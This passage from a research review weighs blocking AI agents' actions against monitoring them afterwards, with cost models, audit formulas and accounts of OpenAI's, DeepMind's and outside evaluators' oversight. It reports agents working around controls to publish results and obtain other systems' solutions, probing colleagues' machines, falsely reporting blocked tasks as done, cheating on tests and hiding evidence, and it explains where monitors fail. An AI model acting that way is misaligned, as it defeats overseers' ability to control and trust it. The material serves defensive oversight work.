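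Enforcement had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted a forbidden call. The share of conversations with such an attempt differed from unmonitored mode by at most 4.5 percentage points in enforce mode and 2.7 in observe mode. The samples were too small to reliably detect a difference below 10 to 13 points, so a smaller deterrent effect is possible.

The design also made a deterrent effect almost impossible to find. A model found out about enforcement only when the software refused a forbidden call, and by then the conversation already counted as one with an attempt. Each conversation started afresh, so the model couldn't remember the refusal in the next one. In all three modes, the system prompts also told the models to read the reason if the software denied a call. The experiment is good evidence that a guard limits the damage from forbidden calls, but it can't show how an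 agent behaves when told about the guard beforehand.

Ghosh found that announcing review reduced cheating on impossible tasks, but did not test announcing blocking. Telling an agent that its actions may be blocked might make it more careful, or might lead it to leave the judgement to the guard. One conversation in Cartagena and Teixeira's data suggests the second possibility. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised an attempt to manipulate it, but decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and requested four secret credentials. The guard blocked the request, but without a guard the model would have received all four.

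The researchers also noticed that when the guard refused an action, some models stopped, others tried a different tool, and a few reported that they had finished the blocked task. The researchers haven't yet measured how often each reaction occurs. If the invoice agent reported a blocked payment as finished, the accounts department might believe that the chair supplier had been paid.

A monitor that reads only the agent's messages could make a similar mistake. When instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 conversations but also made a forbidden call in 211 of them.

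To estimate false blocks, Cartagena and Teixeira counted how often requests for permitted data led to a forbidden call. This happened in 147 of 3,887 conversations, or 3.8 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 92 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for none. In one case, DeepSeek found the setting that the user had asked about and then requested the system's entire configuration, including its secrets. Blocking that call would not have harmed the user, so the true rate of false blocks is probably lower than 3.8 per cent.

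The rate of false blocks was 1.8 per cent with neutral instructions and 7.7 per cent with instructions that encouraged tool use, under the same rules. A company that changes its agent's model or instructions should therefore measure the rate again.

### What prevention costs in speed

Laws and colleagues compared prevention with detection in SAGA, the system whose server decides which agents may contact each other. They were guarding against a corrupted server rather than a misbehaving agent, but the choice is similar. The server can either wait for proof that each change is correct or go ahead while somebody checks.

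The preventive design keeps several copies of the server's database, which must agree before a change takes effect. An ordinary replicated database protects only against copies that stop working. Protecting against *f* corrupted copies that may give false answers, known as Byzantine fault tolerance, requires at least 3*f* + 1 copies in total. The copies must also exchange many more messages, because each has to check what the others received.

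| Design | What happens to a false change | Throughput, compared with ordinary replication |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine fault-tolerant replication | The honest copies reject it | About 1% |
| Monitoring (SAGA-MON) | It takes effect, and the monitor finds it shortly afterwards | About 95% |
| Auditing by clients | It takes effect, and an audit may find it later | About 85% |

These figures are for the server's most common task, arranging contact between two agents. The prototype applied the preventive design only to the database, which accounts for most of the cost. A complete version would also have to replicate the part of the server that makes decisions.

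A throughput of 1 per cent would be unacceptable for a busy server, but the delay to a single task is modest. In tests with agents and servers on different continents, arranging a contact took about 2.5 seconds with the preventive design and about 0.3 seconds with the other designs. Language model processing took between 8 and 34 seconds during the same tasks. A company that makes 400 payments a month could easily wait two more seconds for each, but a platform that arranges thousands of contacts a minute could not.

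The harm from late detection depends on what happened before the detection. The operator can restore a corrupted server from a clean copy, and a user can then correct a policy that the server had altered. Other damage may be permanent. SAGA allows each person only one registration, so if the server stored a false one, it may keep the user out even after the repair. If the server let a malicious agent contact another agent, restoring the server doesn't undo the contact. Stolen passwords also remain useful to a thief, perhaps on other websites. None of the three designs prevents a corrupted server from copying private data.

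### Canary audits and the time to detection

The client audits in the table work by sending the server requests with known right answers, called canary actions. In each round, an auditor makes four checks:

1. It tries to register a user with invalid credentials, which the server should refuse.
2. It registers an agent, revokes it and tries to reach it, which should fail.
3. It registers two agents whose policies forbid contact between them and tests whether the server keeps them apart.
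4. It registers two agents whose policies allow contact and tests whether the server connects them.

The fourth check matters because a server that refused everything would pass the other three. A company could test its payment gateway the same way, by sending one cent to an unregistered account, which the gateway should refuse, and one cent to the company's own second account, which it should allow. The reconciler would need a list of these test payments so that it doesn't report them as unexplained.

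Suppose the server corrupts each request with probability *a*, and a check that meets a corrupted request reveals it with probability *q*. One check then finds the fault with probability *aq*. If a round has *m* checks, all of them miss with probability (1 − *aq*)^*m*, so the round succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *aq*)^*m*. The average number of rounds needed is one divided by that probability. With a gap of *g* seconds from one round to the next, the expected time to detection is:

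*g* / (1 − (1 − *aq*)^*m*)

Laws and colleagues use a gap of 15 seconds between rounds, four checks per round and *q* = 1. If the server corrupts 5 per cent of requests, each round detects the fault with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.185, and the expected time to detection is about 81 seconds. There is still about a one-in-three chance that the fault is undetected after 81 seconds, and it takes 23 rounds, or nearly six minutes, to bring the chance of detection to 99 per cent.

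The expected time grows as corruption becomes rarer, but the damage hardly changes. The last column of this table assumes the server handles ten requests a second.

| Share of requests corrupted | Expected time to detection | Corrupted requests by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 seconds | 59 |
| 5% | 81 seconds | 40 |
| 0.1% | 63 minutes | 38 |

When *a* is small, the expected time is close to *g*/(*maq*), so the number of corrupted requests is close to the request rate multiplied by *g*/(*mq*), which doesn't depend on *a*. The auditor can reduce that number by running the rounds more often, but each round uses some of the server's capacity. The 85 per cent throughput applies when audits make up a quarter of all traffic, a share the researchers chose. Lighter auditing would use less capacity but find faults later.

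The formula assumes that the server cannot distinguish audits from ordinary requests. If it could, it could answer every audit correctly, and the formula would fail. The formula also fails if the server gives faulty answers to only one customer's agents, because the auditor's test accounts would be unaffected. The experiment found about as many faults as the formula predicts, but its simulated server corrupted requests at random from all users, as the formula assumes.

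### Rare harm and the number of false alerts

A monitor can detect a harmful action quickly and still be of little use if its report is lost among false ones. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor detects 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes about 84 hours.

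In general, if *p* is the harmful share of all actions, *d* the share of harmful actions that the monitor detects and *v* the share of harmless actions that it flags, then:

share of alerts that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*v*)

Raising *d* from 90 to 100 per cent in the example would add one true alert. For half of the alerts to be true, *v* would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent, or one in 11,000 harmless actions.

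Tests of monitors tend to hide this problem because harmful runs are common in them. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of programs that look for unusual or hijacked agents. An agent is hijacked when it follows instructions that an attacker planted in the material it reads. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test cases, depending on the evaluation, and no evaluation varied its share. The researchers then measured the error rates of several detectors on a public collection of simulated sessions, and calculated what would happen if attackers hijacked 2 per cent of sessions.

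| Detector | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of the tools used and the agent's behaviour | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Neural network that reads the order of the calls | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 233 | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 324 | 5.4% |

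AlignmentCheck is a published monitor that uses a language model to check whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's goal. The neural network detects the fewest hijacked sessions of the four but is probably the most useful, because a person could read its 58 alerts.

The statistical model scores a hijacked session higher than a harmless one 88 per cent of the time, but it produces about 12 false alerts for every true one. If attackers hijacked only one session in 1,000, about one alert in 250 would be true. The model flags 12 per cent of ordinary harmless sessions and 39 per cent of those that the collection includes as difficult cases, so the share of false alerts also depends on the mix of harmless sessions.

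A monitor's error rates can also change from one set of tasks to another. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged only 3.8 per cent of harmless runs. If 2 per cent of runs were attacks, 32 per cent of its alerts would be true. The Llama version was slightly better on the first collection but much worse on AgentDojo, where under 10 per cent of its alerts would be true. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on the first collection did no better than chance on AgentDojo. A company therefore can't rely on a vendor's false-alarm rate until it has measured the rate on its own agents.

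Raising the alarm threshold removes false alarms without losing true ones only if the true ones score higher. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4 and 57.9 per cent of the alarms from widely used monitors were raised on safe runs. The true and false alarms often had similar scores, so a higher threshold would have removed both.

Whether flags are counted per call or per run also matters, especially if an alert halts the agent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for calls in which an agent leaks information. With a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of calls, 59 per cent of runs contained at least one flagged call. Reviewers might be able to check each flagged call, but halting the agent at every flag would interrupt most runs.

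### An illustrative rule for choosing

A guard with the same error rates as the monitor in the first example would refuse about 1,000 harmless actions instead of reporting them. To decide whether that is worthwhile, a company has to estimate the cost of both kinds of mistake. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes two ways to set an alarm threshold. An operator can fix a budget of false alarms and catch as much as possible within it, or can assign a benefit to each correct alarm and a cost to each false one and maximise the net benefit. The paper gives no figures for the cost of an unnecessary review or a wrongly blocked action in a real application.

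The rule below takes the second approach. It and its numbers are an illustration for the invoice agent, not a measurement.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of payments that are harmful | 0.001 |
| *H* | Loss from a harmful payment | 5,000 euros |
| *t* | Share of harmful payments that the guard blocks | 0.9 |
| *d* | Share of harmful payments that the monitor detects later | 0.9 |
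| *r* | Share of the loss that the company can still reverse at that point | 0.8 or 0.95 |
| *f* | Share of harmless payments that the guard blocks | 0.02 |
| *B* | Cost of blocking a harmless payment | 20 euros |
| *c* | Cost of delaying each payment for the check | 0.05 euros |

The guard saves *pHt* per payment on average, and it costs (1 − *p*)*fB* in false blocks plus *c* in delay. The monitor saves *pHdr*. Enforcement is therefore the better choice when:

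*pH*(*t* − *dr*) > (1 − *p*)*fB* + *c*

The right-hand side comes to about 0.45 euros per payment. If the company can reverse 80 per cent of a loss, the left-hand side is 5 × (0.9 − 0.72), or 0.90 euros, and enforcement wins. If it can reverse 95 per cent, the left-hand side falls to about 0.23 euros and monitoring wins. The two are equal when *r* is about 0.90. Over 1,000 payments, with one harmful payment expected among them, the costs in euros are:

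| Arrangement | Losses not prevented or recovered | False blocks | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Guard | 500 | 400 | 50 | 950 |
| Monitor, 80% reversible | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Monitor, 95% reversible | 725 | 0 | 0 | 725 |

This comparison slightly understates the cost of monitoring because it leaves out the time people spend reading alerts. If the monitor flags 2 per cent of harmless payments and each alert takes 5 euros of staff time, monitoring costs another 100 euros. Enforcement then costs less up to an *r* of about 0.92.

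The choice depends heavily on the false-block rate, *f*, and on how common harm is. If the company can reverse 80 per cent of the loss, enforcement stops being worthwhile when *f* exceeds about 4.3 per cent, and some of the guards already described had measured rates well above that. Even if the company can reverse none of the loss, this guard barely breaks even when only one payment in 10,000 is harmful, as in the base-rate example.

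The share blocked and the share detected may also differ. A monitor can use facts that don't exist when the guard decides, such as the warehouse's report that no chairs arrived. If such facts raised *d* to 0.98 while the guard blocked only 80 per cent of harmful payments, monitoring would be the better choice even with *r* at 0.8.

The most important number is often *r*, which falls with time. The company may recover all of a payment if the alert comes while the bank is still holding it, but by the next morning the company has to ask the recipient to return the money, and the recipient may ignore the request. A company can therefore improve a monitor by shortening its detection lag or by asking the bank to hold large payments for longer. Waiting for warning signs may not help. In Ghosh's main study, half of the cheats had happened by the model's fourth turn, and 16 of 55 came before the agent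 had run any tests. A run of failed tests predicted cheating no better than chance.

For a leaked customer list, *r* is close to zero, because nobody can make the recipients forget it. A monitor would still be useful if the agent was about to leak a second list, but the rule ignores this because it treats every action as a separate event. The rule also compares only averages. A company that could not survive one payment of five million euros should block any such payment that lacks approval, even if the expected loss is small.

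### Why blocking does not replace auditing

Nian and colleagues argue that a company with a good guard still needs a monitor, although the rule might suggest otherwise. They say that a "blocked action still needs an explanation", that an allowed action still needs a record, and that somebody must be able to trace a human decision to overrule the guard. The evidence in their paper helps to test this argument.

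Aegis, a pre-execution checker, blocked all 48 of the attacks chosen for its test. A guard that missed 6 per cent of such attacks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of blocking all 48, and real attacks may differ from the chosen ones. A record of allowed actions is the only way to find the attacks that got through. Aegis also stopped a few harmless calls. Unless somebody reviews a record of what the agent asked for, a company using such a guard will learn that a block was wrong only through a complaint, such as one from a supplier.

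The argument is weaker for simple limits. If the bank itself refuses every payment above 5,000 euros, checking each payment against that limit would waste time. The company would still need to know that the limit was in force, but it could confirm this by occasionally attempting a test payment above 5,000 euros.

Aegis signs a record of every decision, so it both blocks and records. But its record, like any guard's, omits payments that took another route, which only the bank's statement would reveal. An independent audit is therefore needed as well as the guard's own log. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from tools they built themselves, and that they have not carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. Their argument that audits are necessary is well reasoned, but they have yet to show how well an audit works in practice.

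In the cost example, the guard alone costs 950 euros per 1,000 payments, including 500 euros lost to harmful payments it misses. Adding the monitor saves 360 of those 500 euros if it is as likely to detect these payments as any other harmful payments and 80 per cent of the loss is reversible. Reading the alerts costs 100 euros, so the guard and monitor together cost 690 euros. The monitor alone costs 1,500 euros, including the cost of reading its alerts.

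With 95 per cent of the loss reversible, the pair costs about 620 euros, compared with 825 for the monitor alone. So adding a guard can be worthwhile even where the rule prefers monitoring, because the rule assumes that the company must choose one. For a company that already has a monitor, the condition for adding a guard is:

*pHt*(1 − *dr*) > (1 − *p*)*fB* + *c*

This holds only if the guard and the monitor make mistakes independently. If both miss the same 10 per cent of harmful payments, the monitor catches nothing that the guard missed, and the original rule applies. A second model that reads the same invoice and purchase order may well make the same mistakes as the first, so the monitor should use other evidence, such as bank or warehouse records.

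A company can also enforce rules on some actions and only monitor others. Laws and colleagues designed a hybrid version of SAGA that splits the register of agents into parts, protects the most sensitive parts with Byzantine fault-tolerant replication and monitors the rest. With one part in ten protected this way, arranging a contact took about 0.6 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds when every part was. Agents in the protected parts still wait for the slower process, but for them the wait is worthwhile. Similarly, the invoice agent's gateway could hold payments to new accounts for approval and let payments to familiar suppliers through for a monitor to review afterwards.

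### Running a policy in observe mode first

To measure *f* before any supplier is harmed, a company can run the guard's rules in observe mode, much as network administrators use a sensor's simulation mode. Someone then checks whether the guard's refusals would have been right.

If a trial covers 1,000 harmless payments and the rules would have blocked 20 of them, the estimated rate of wrong blocking is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. The whole interval is below 4.3 per cent, the rate above which enforcement costs more than it saves in the example, so the company could switch the rules on with some confidence. At 400 payments a month, the trial would take two and a half months. Applying the rules to past payments would be quicker, provided the company used the supplier register as it stood on the date of each payment.

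During the trial, the company has only a monitor. With 80 per cent of losses reversible, the monitor costs 450 euros more than the guard per 1,000 payments, before the cost of reading alerts. This is a modest sum for finding out whether the rules work. But relying on a monitor alone could be far too risky for an action such as deleting the company's accounts, where one mistake would be permanent. Such actions should need a person's approval from the first day, while the rules for everything else are on trial.

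The company learns much less from observe mode about *t*, the share of harmful payments that the guard would block. If one payment in 1,000 is harmful, the trial might contain one or none. The company therefore has to add many test payments that the rules should refuse, because even a guard that blocks 48 out of 48 could still miss one attack in twenty.

The trial also can't show how the agent would respond to a refusal, because in observe mode the agent's payments succeed and it moves on to the next invoice. After a real refusal, it might try again, look for another tool or report a payment that never happened. The company could therefore begin enforcement with a small share of payments, perhaps those below 100 euros, and compare the agent's reports with the bank's record before extending enforcement to the rest.

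## How monitoring and enforcement are used in practice

The companies that build the most capable models also run them as agents on their own code and inside their own networks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published accounts of how they oversee these agents. Both combine monitors with controls that can stop an agent, but the published figures are too limited for an outsider to judge how well the combination works.

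### OpenAI's monitor for its own agents

*How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, which OpenAI posted in March 2026, describes a monitor for the company's internal coding agents. An agent is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers and users want. The monitor reported on sessions after they ended, and OpenAI planned to block some actions before they ran. OpenAI was soon using an agent that worked alone for days, and a report at the end is little help with such an agent.

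OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work autonomously for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During limited internal use, it did things that OpenAI's tests had not revealed, and the company paused access.

Many existing controls judge one action at a time, and such checks can fail. In one case, a model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A control blocked the first attempt, but the model worked around it and openly described doing so, both to the user and in its reasoning. Any monitor that read the model's text could easily have caught this.

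OpenAI therefore built a monitor that examines everything the agent has done in the session so far. Like the history-based rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested, it can catch a series of steps that look harmless individually.

If the monitor finds signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then inspects the session and decides whether it should continue. OpenAI doesn't say whether the monitor must check each action before the agent takes it, or what happens to the agent if the monitor fails.

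Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The comparison is rough, because the post gives no counts and a replayed agent doesn't always repeat what it did the first time.

One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the agent had permission to end, but it timed out and did no harm. In another case, the agent had no good reason to log in to its user's other machines, or to try to get into colleagues' machines, which it failed to do. "Low severity" seems to describe only the harm these actions did. A company that sets up its own monitor might prefer to grade a miss by the harm it could have caused.

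OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. This is encouraging, but OpenAI relies partly on the monitor to detect circumvention, so it may not know about cases the monitor missed. The company had also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and had trained this model to do better. Any improvement in the model's behaviour may be due as much to the training as to the monitor.

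The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative. OpenAI has since worked on reducing unnecessary interruptions but hasn't published a false-alarm rate. An unnecessary pause can cause a long delay when an agent works for days at a time. If the monitor pauses a session at 6 p.m. on Friday and the user doesn't look at it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent loses 63 hours.

### Google DeepMind's roadmap

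Google DeepMind published its *AI Control Roadmap* in June 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, describes it as a plan to police the agents inside Google's own AI research organisation and says the company released it to help other laboratories do the same. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), the plan treats agents as potential insider threats, a computer security term for people who misuse access that an organisation has legitimately given them. An organisation can guard against such misuse without assuming that anyone is malicious, as a bank does when it limits what each clerk can do.

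eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* (2026) lists monitoring, access controls and blocking among the safeguards, which are meant to limit the damage if a model turns out to be misaligned. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* gives more of the structure. There are four levels of detection (D1 to D4) and three of response (R1 to R3), and they rise as models become better at evading detection and carrying out attacks.

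Detection measures include monitoring an agent's written reasoning, its actions and its activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Responses include alerts, the ability to shut an agent down, and access control, which is the only one of the three that can block the first bad action.

Most companies could copy only part of this. Activations exist only on the computers that run the model, so a company that rents its model from a provider normally can't read them. Some providers also encrypt the model's reasoning, as Bühler and colleagues noted. The company with the invoice agent would have to rely mainly on monitoring the agent's actions.

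Google DeepMind has run a prototype non-blocking monitor on one million coding-agent tasks. The Decoder describes the agents' behavior as overzealous rather than malicious, and OpenAI's examples from July fit that description.

The reason an agent misbehaves affects which response will work. An overzealous agent will often stop when refused with a clear reason, as the models Zheng and colleagues tested usually did, whereas an agent trying to do harm would have a reason to hide its next attempt. A million tasks with overzealous agents are therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor would work against a deceptive one.

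OpenAI's account is more useful for learning how monitoring fails, because it describes specific failures and what OpenAI changed afterwards. The roadmap's advantage is that it links stronger safeguards to more capable models in advance, so Google doesn't have to wait for an incident before deciding what to add.

### How long the activity lasted

In one of OpenAI's failures, the company set its model to work on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's own instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions and then published its method.

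OpenAI closed the submission and says it did so "quickly", but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark. The submission was on a public site, so outsiders can check this part of OpenAI's account.

A fast response after publication was of little use, because nobody can withdraw a method that others have read. The session had to be paused in the hour before publication. A monitor that followed the session as it ran and detected the repeated attempts could have done this, but a report at the end of the session would have come too late.

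Detection lag varied widely in two other incidents in 2026. At Meta, an internal agent exposed data for two hours. The other incident involved access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The access took place in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August, at least a month later.

The two figures measure slightly different things. The two hours is how long the data was exposed, and somebody may have noticed the problem well before fixing it. The month or more in the Medicare case is the time between the access and OpenAI's discovery of it, which doesn't show when the access stopped or what stopped it. A company that wants to learn from its incidents should record when the harmful action began, when somebody able to respond learned of it, and when it ended, so that it can assess its monitor by the first interval and its controls by the second.

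### What it costs to monitor whole sessions

Monitoring takes computing capacity that a company could otherwise use to train or run models. In an August 2026 interview quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems.

The cost of monitoring a whole trajectory can grow much faster than the trajectory itself. Suppose each action adds *k* tokens to the record, and the monitor rereads the entire record after every action. Over *n* actions, it reads:

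*k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens

A monitor that rereads the whole record after each action would process about 250 million tokens in a session of 1,000 actions of 500 tokens each, although the finished record is only 500,000 tokens long. Doubling the length of the session would roughly quadruple the total.

A monitor that rereads the record after every 50 actions would need about 5.3 million tokens for the same session. But an agent that did something harmful just after one check could take another 49 actions before the next. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI hasn't published how often its monitor runs or what it costs. A company could also reread the record more often when the agent is close to an irreversible action, such as a payment, and less often while it is just reading invoices.

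### Records held by different companies

When an agent acts on another organisation's system, that organisation records the effect, while the agent's operator records what led to it. For example, a company whose agent handles invoices can ask its bank for a statement, but it does not have a similar arrangement with every website the agent visits.

Where several agents work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates them, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. The document came out of a conference in Singapore and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The operator is a sensible choice, but may have no right to read another company's logs. The document also cites a Cooperative AI Foundation report, which warns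 that commercial sensitivities can complicate even joint testing of agents from different companies.

Establishing whose agent did something is easier. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing web requests, so a website can verify that a request came from the agent. Casper and Mindermann also describe a Chinese government guide that calls for a central register listing each agent's developer and declared capabilities. An organisation that found strange requests in its records would then know whom to contact, which might shorten a lag as long as the one in the Medicare case.

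Identity is harder to manage when agents exist only briefly. Some systems create an agent for a single task, copy it and delete it soon afterwards, so permanent credentials for each one are impractical. The alternative is a temporary credential that also identifies whoever the agent acts for. If the invoice agent created a helper to pay for the chairs, the bank's record could show that the helper made the payment and that the accounts department authorised it.

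### What outside reviewers can read

A company's account of its own monitor can include only the problems that the company found. Outside testers can look for others. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October, METR and an employee of Redwood Research reported previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

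METR's July 2026 paper *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* outlines the questions a thorough investigation should answer, the access it might require and how the investigators should share what they find. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat observability tools, the software that records and displays what agents do, as critical to security. In Ghosh's 40 runs, a model had the chance to alter its transcript and never did, which suggests that such cover-ups are not yet routine. Still, the invoice company should guard the program that records payments about as carefully as the bank login.

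Outsiders' access varies a great deal. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Later in the year, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, like an auditor who has only the agent's log, reviewers who have only a company's report probably can't find an incident that it leaves out, though they can find a weak argument in it.

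Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let outsiders read the material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company.

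Better access and better terms can make a review more informative. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review concerns the automation of research rather than monitoring, but it does show readers where METR and Anthropic differ.

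On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the assessors may receive access to monitoring systems, source code, training data and the researchers responsible. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access.

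Apollo's part of the work bears most directly on monitoring. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI. Among other claims, they will test whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

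The material for Apollo's first stage includes OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged. Apollo can use the flagged behaviour to judge false alarms, but not to estimate what the systems missed. For that, it would need to read a sample of sessions the systems passed, or run tests containing known misbehaviour. The agreement provides the tools and computing capacity for independent tests.

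### How much six people can read

Anthropic's METR team has six members. In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects a team of this size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. By contrast, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

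Krell's objection is right if auditing means reading everything. Six reviewers who spend 40 hours a week reading agent sessions, at five minutes per session, would get through 2,880 a week. At that rate, they would need nearly seven years to read the million tasks on which Google DeepMind tried its monitor.

But reviewers can learn a good deal from a sample. If they read 2,880 sessions chosen at random from the million and found no serious misbehaviour, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it occurred in at most about 0.1 per cent of sessions. This assumes that they would recognise misbehaviour when they read it, which is optimistic at five minutes a session. Even then, up to about 1,000 of the million sessions could contain serious misbehaviour. That might be tolerable for the chair payments but not for sessions that could cause a disaster.

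A monitor helps by narrowing down what people read. If it flagged 0.5 per cent of the million sessions, the six reviewers could read all 5,000 in less than two weeks. They should also read some unflagged sessions to learn how much the monitor misses. Because harm is rare, base rates suggest that most flags will be false, in which case the reviewers will spend much of those two weeks on harmless sessions.

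Companies can also cover more sessions with the same number of reviewers by letting models do more of the oversight. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly do this, including for safety tests, and warn that people may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself. Someone therefore has to check the reviewing model as well as the sessions.

### What the EU AI Act requires

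So far these companies have mostly chosen what to record and who to show it to. The European Union's AI Act will require some recording and disclosure for high-risk systems, which include those used to choose job applicants or decide who receives credit. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Four of its articles are relevant to monitoring and stopping an agent.

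| Article | Who is responsible | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider and deployer | People can oversee the system while it is in use, and can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give the oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

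The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, since paying a company's suppliers isn't among the listed uses.

None of the four articles requires an independent record. The system produces the log, and the provider or deployer keeps it. A company that wanted to reconcile its log with a second record would have to obtain that record on its own initiative.

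The stop button in Article 14 is also weaker than an enforcement point, because its value depends on how soon a person notices the problem. The article doesn't generally require actions to wait for approval. Its closest requirement to that covers systems that identify people at a distance, for instance from camera images. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

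### Auditability in the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is a non-binding scientific document, but it deals with agents more directly than the AI Act does. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents lists auditability as the third of ten principles, meaning that an agent's decisions and actions must remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" both during a run and afterwards.

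The report recommends that agent developers build logs that record inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions. It recommends that deployers adapt the logging to their own use of the agent, protect the logs, and set up alerts so that somebody can respond to an incident.

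Some existing recorders provide less than this. Agent Flight Recorder, for example, leaves out the model's reasoning. A record of rejected plans would help somebody investigating the payment for the chairs. It could show, for example, that the agent had considered asking a clerk about the new account number and decided against it. Casper and Mindermann also cite Google's advice to secure the logs separately.

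Casper and Mindermann conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. Tamper evidence goes beyond the AI Act's article on record-keeping, which requires automatic recording but doesn't mention protection against later edits. The principle calls for verification but not for a second record from another party, which would expose an omission.

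OpenAI has proposed giving users a ledger of the actions an agent has taken for them, which they can check afterwards instead of approving each step. For example, if an agent pays a company's suppliers, the accounts department could receive a list every evening with the supplier, amount and reference number of each payment, and a clerk could compare it with the bank statement the next morning.
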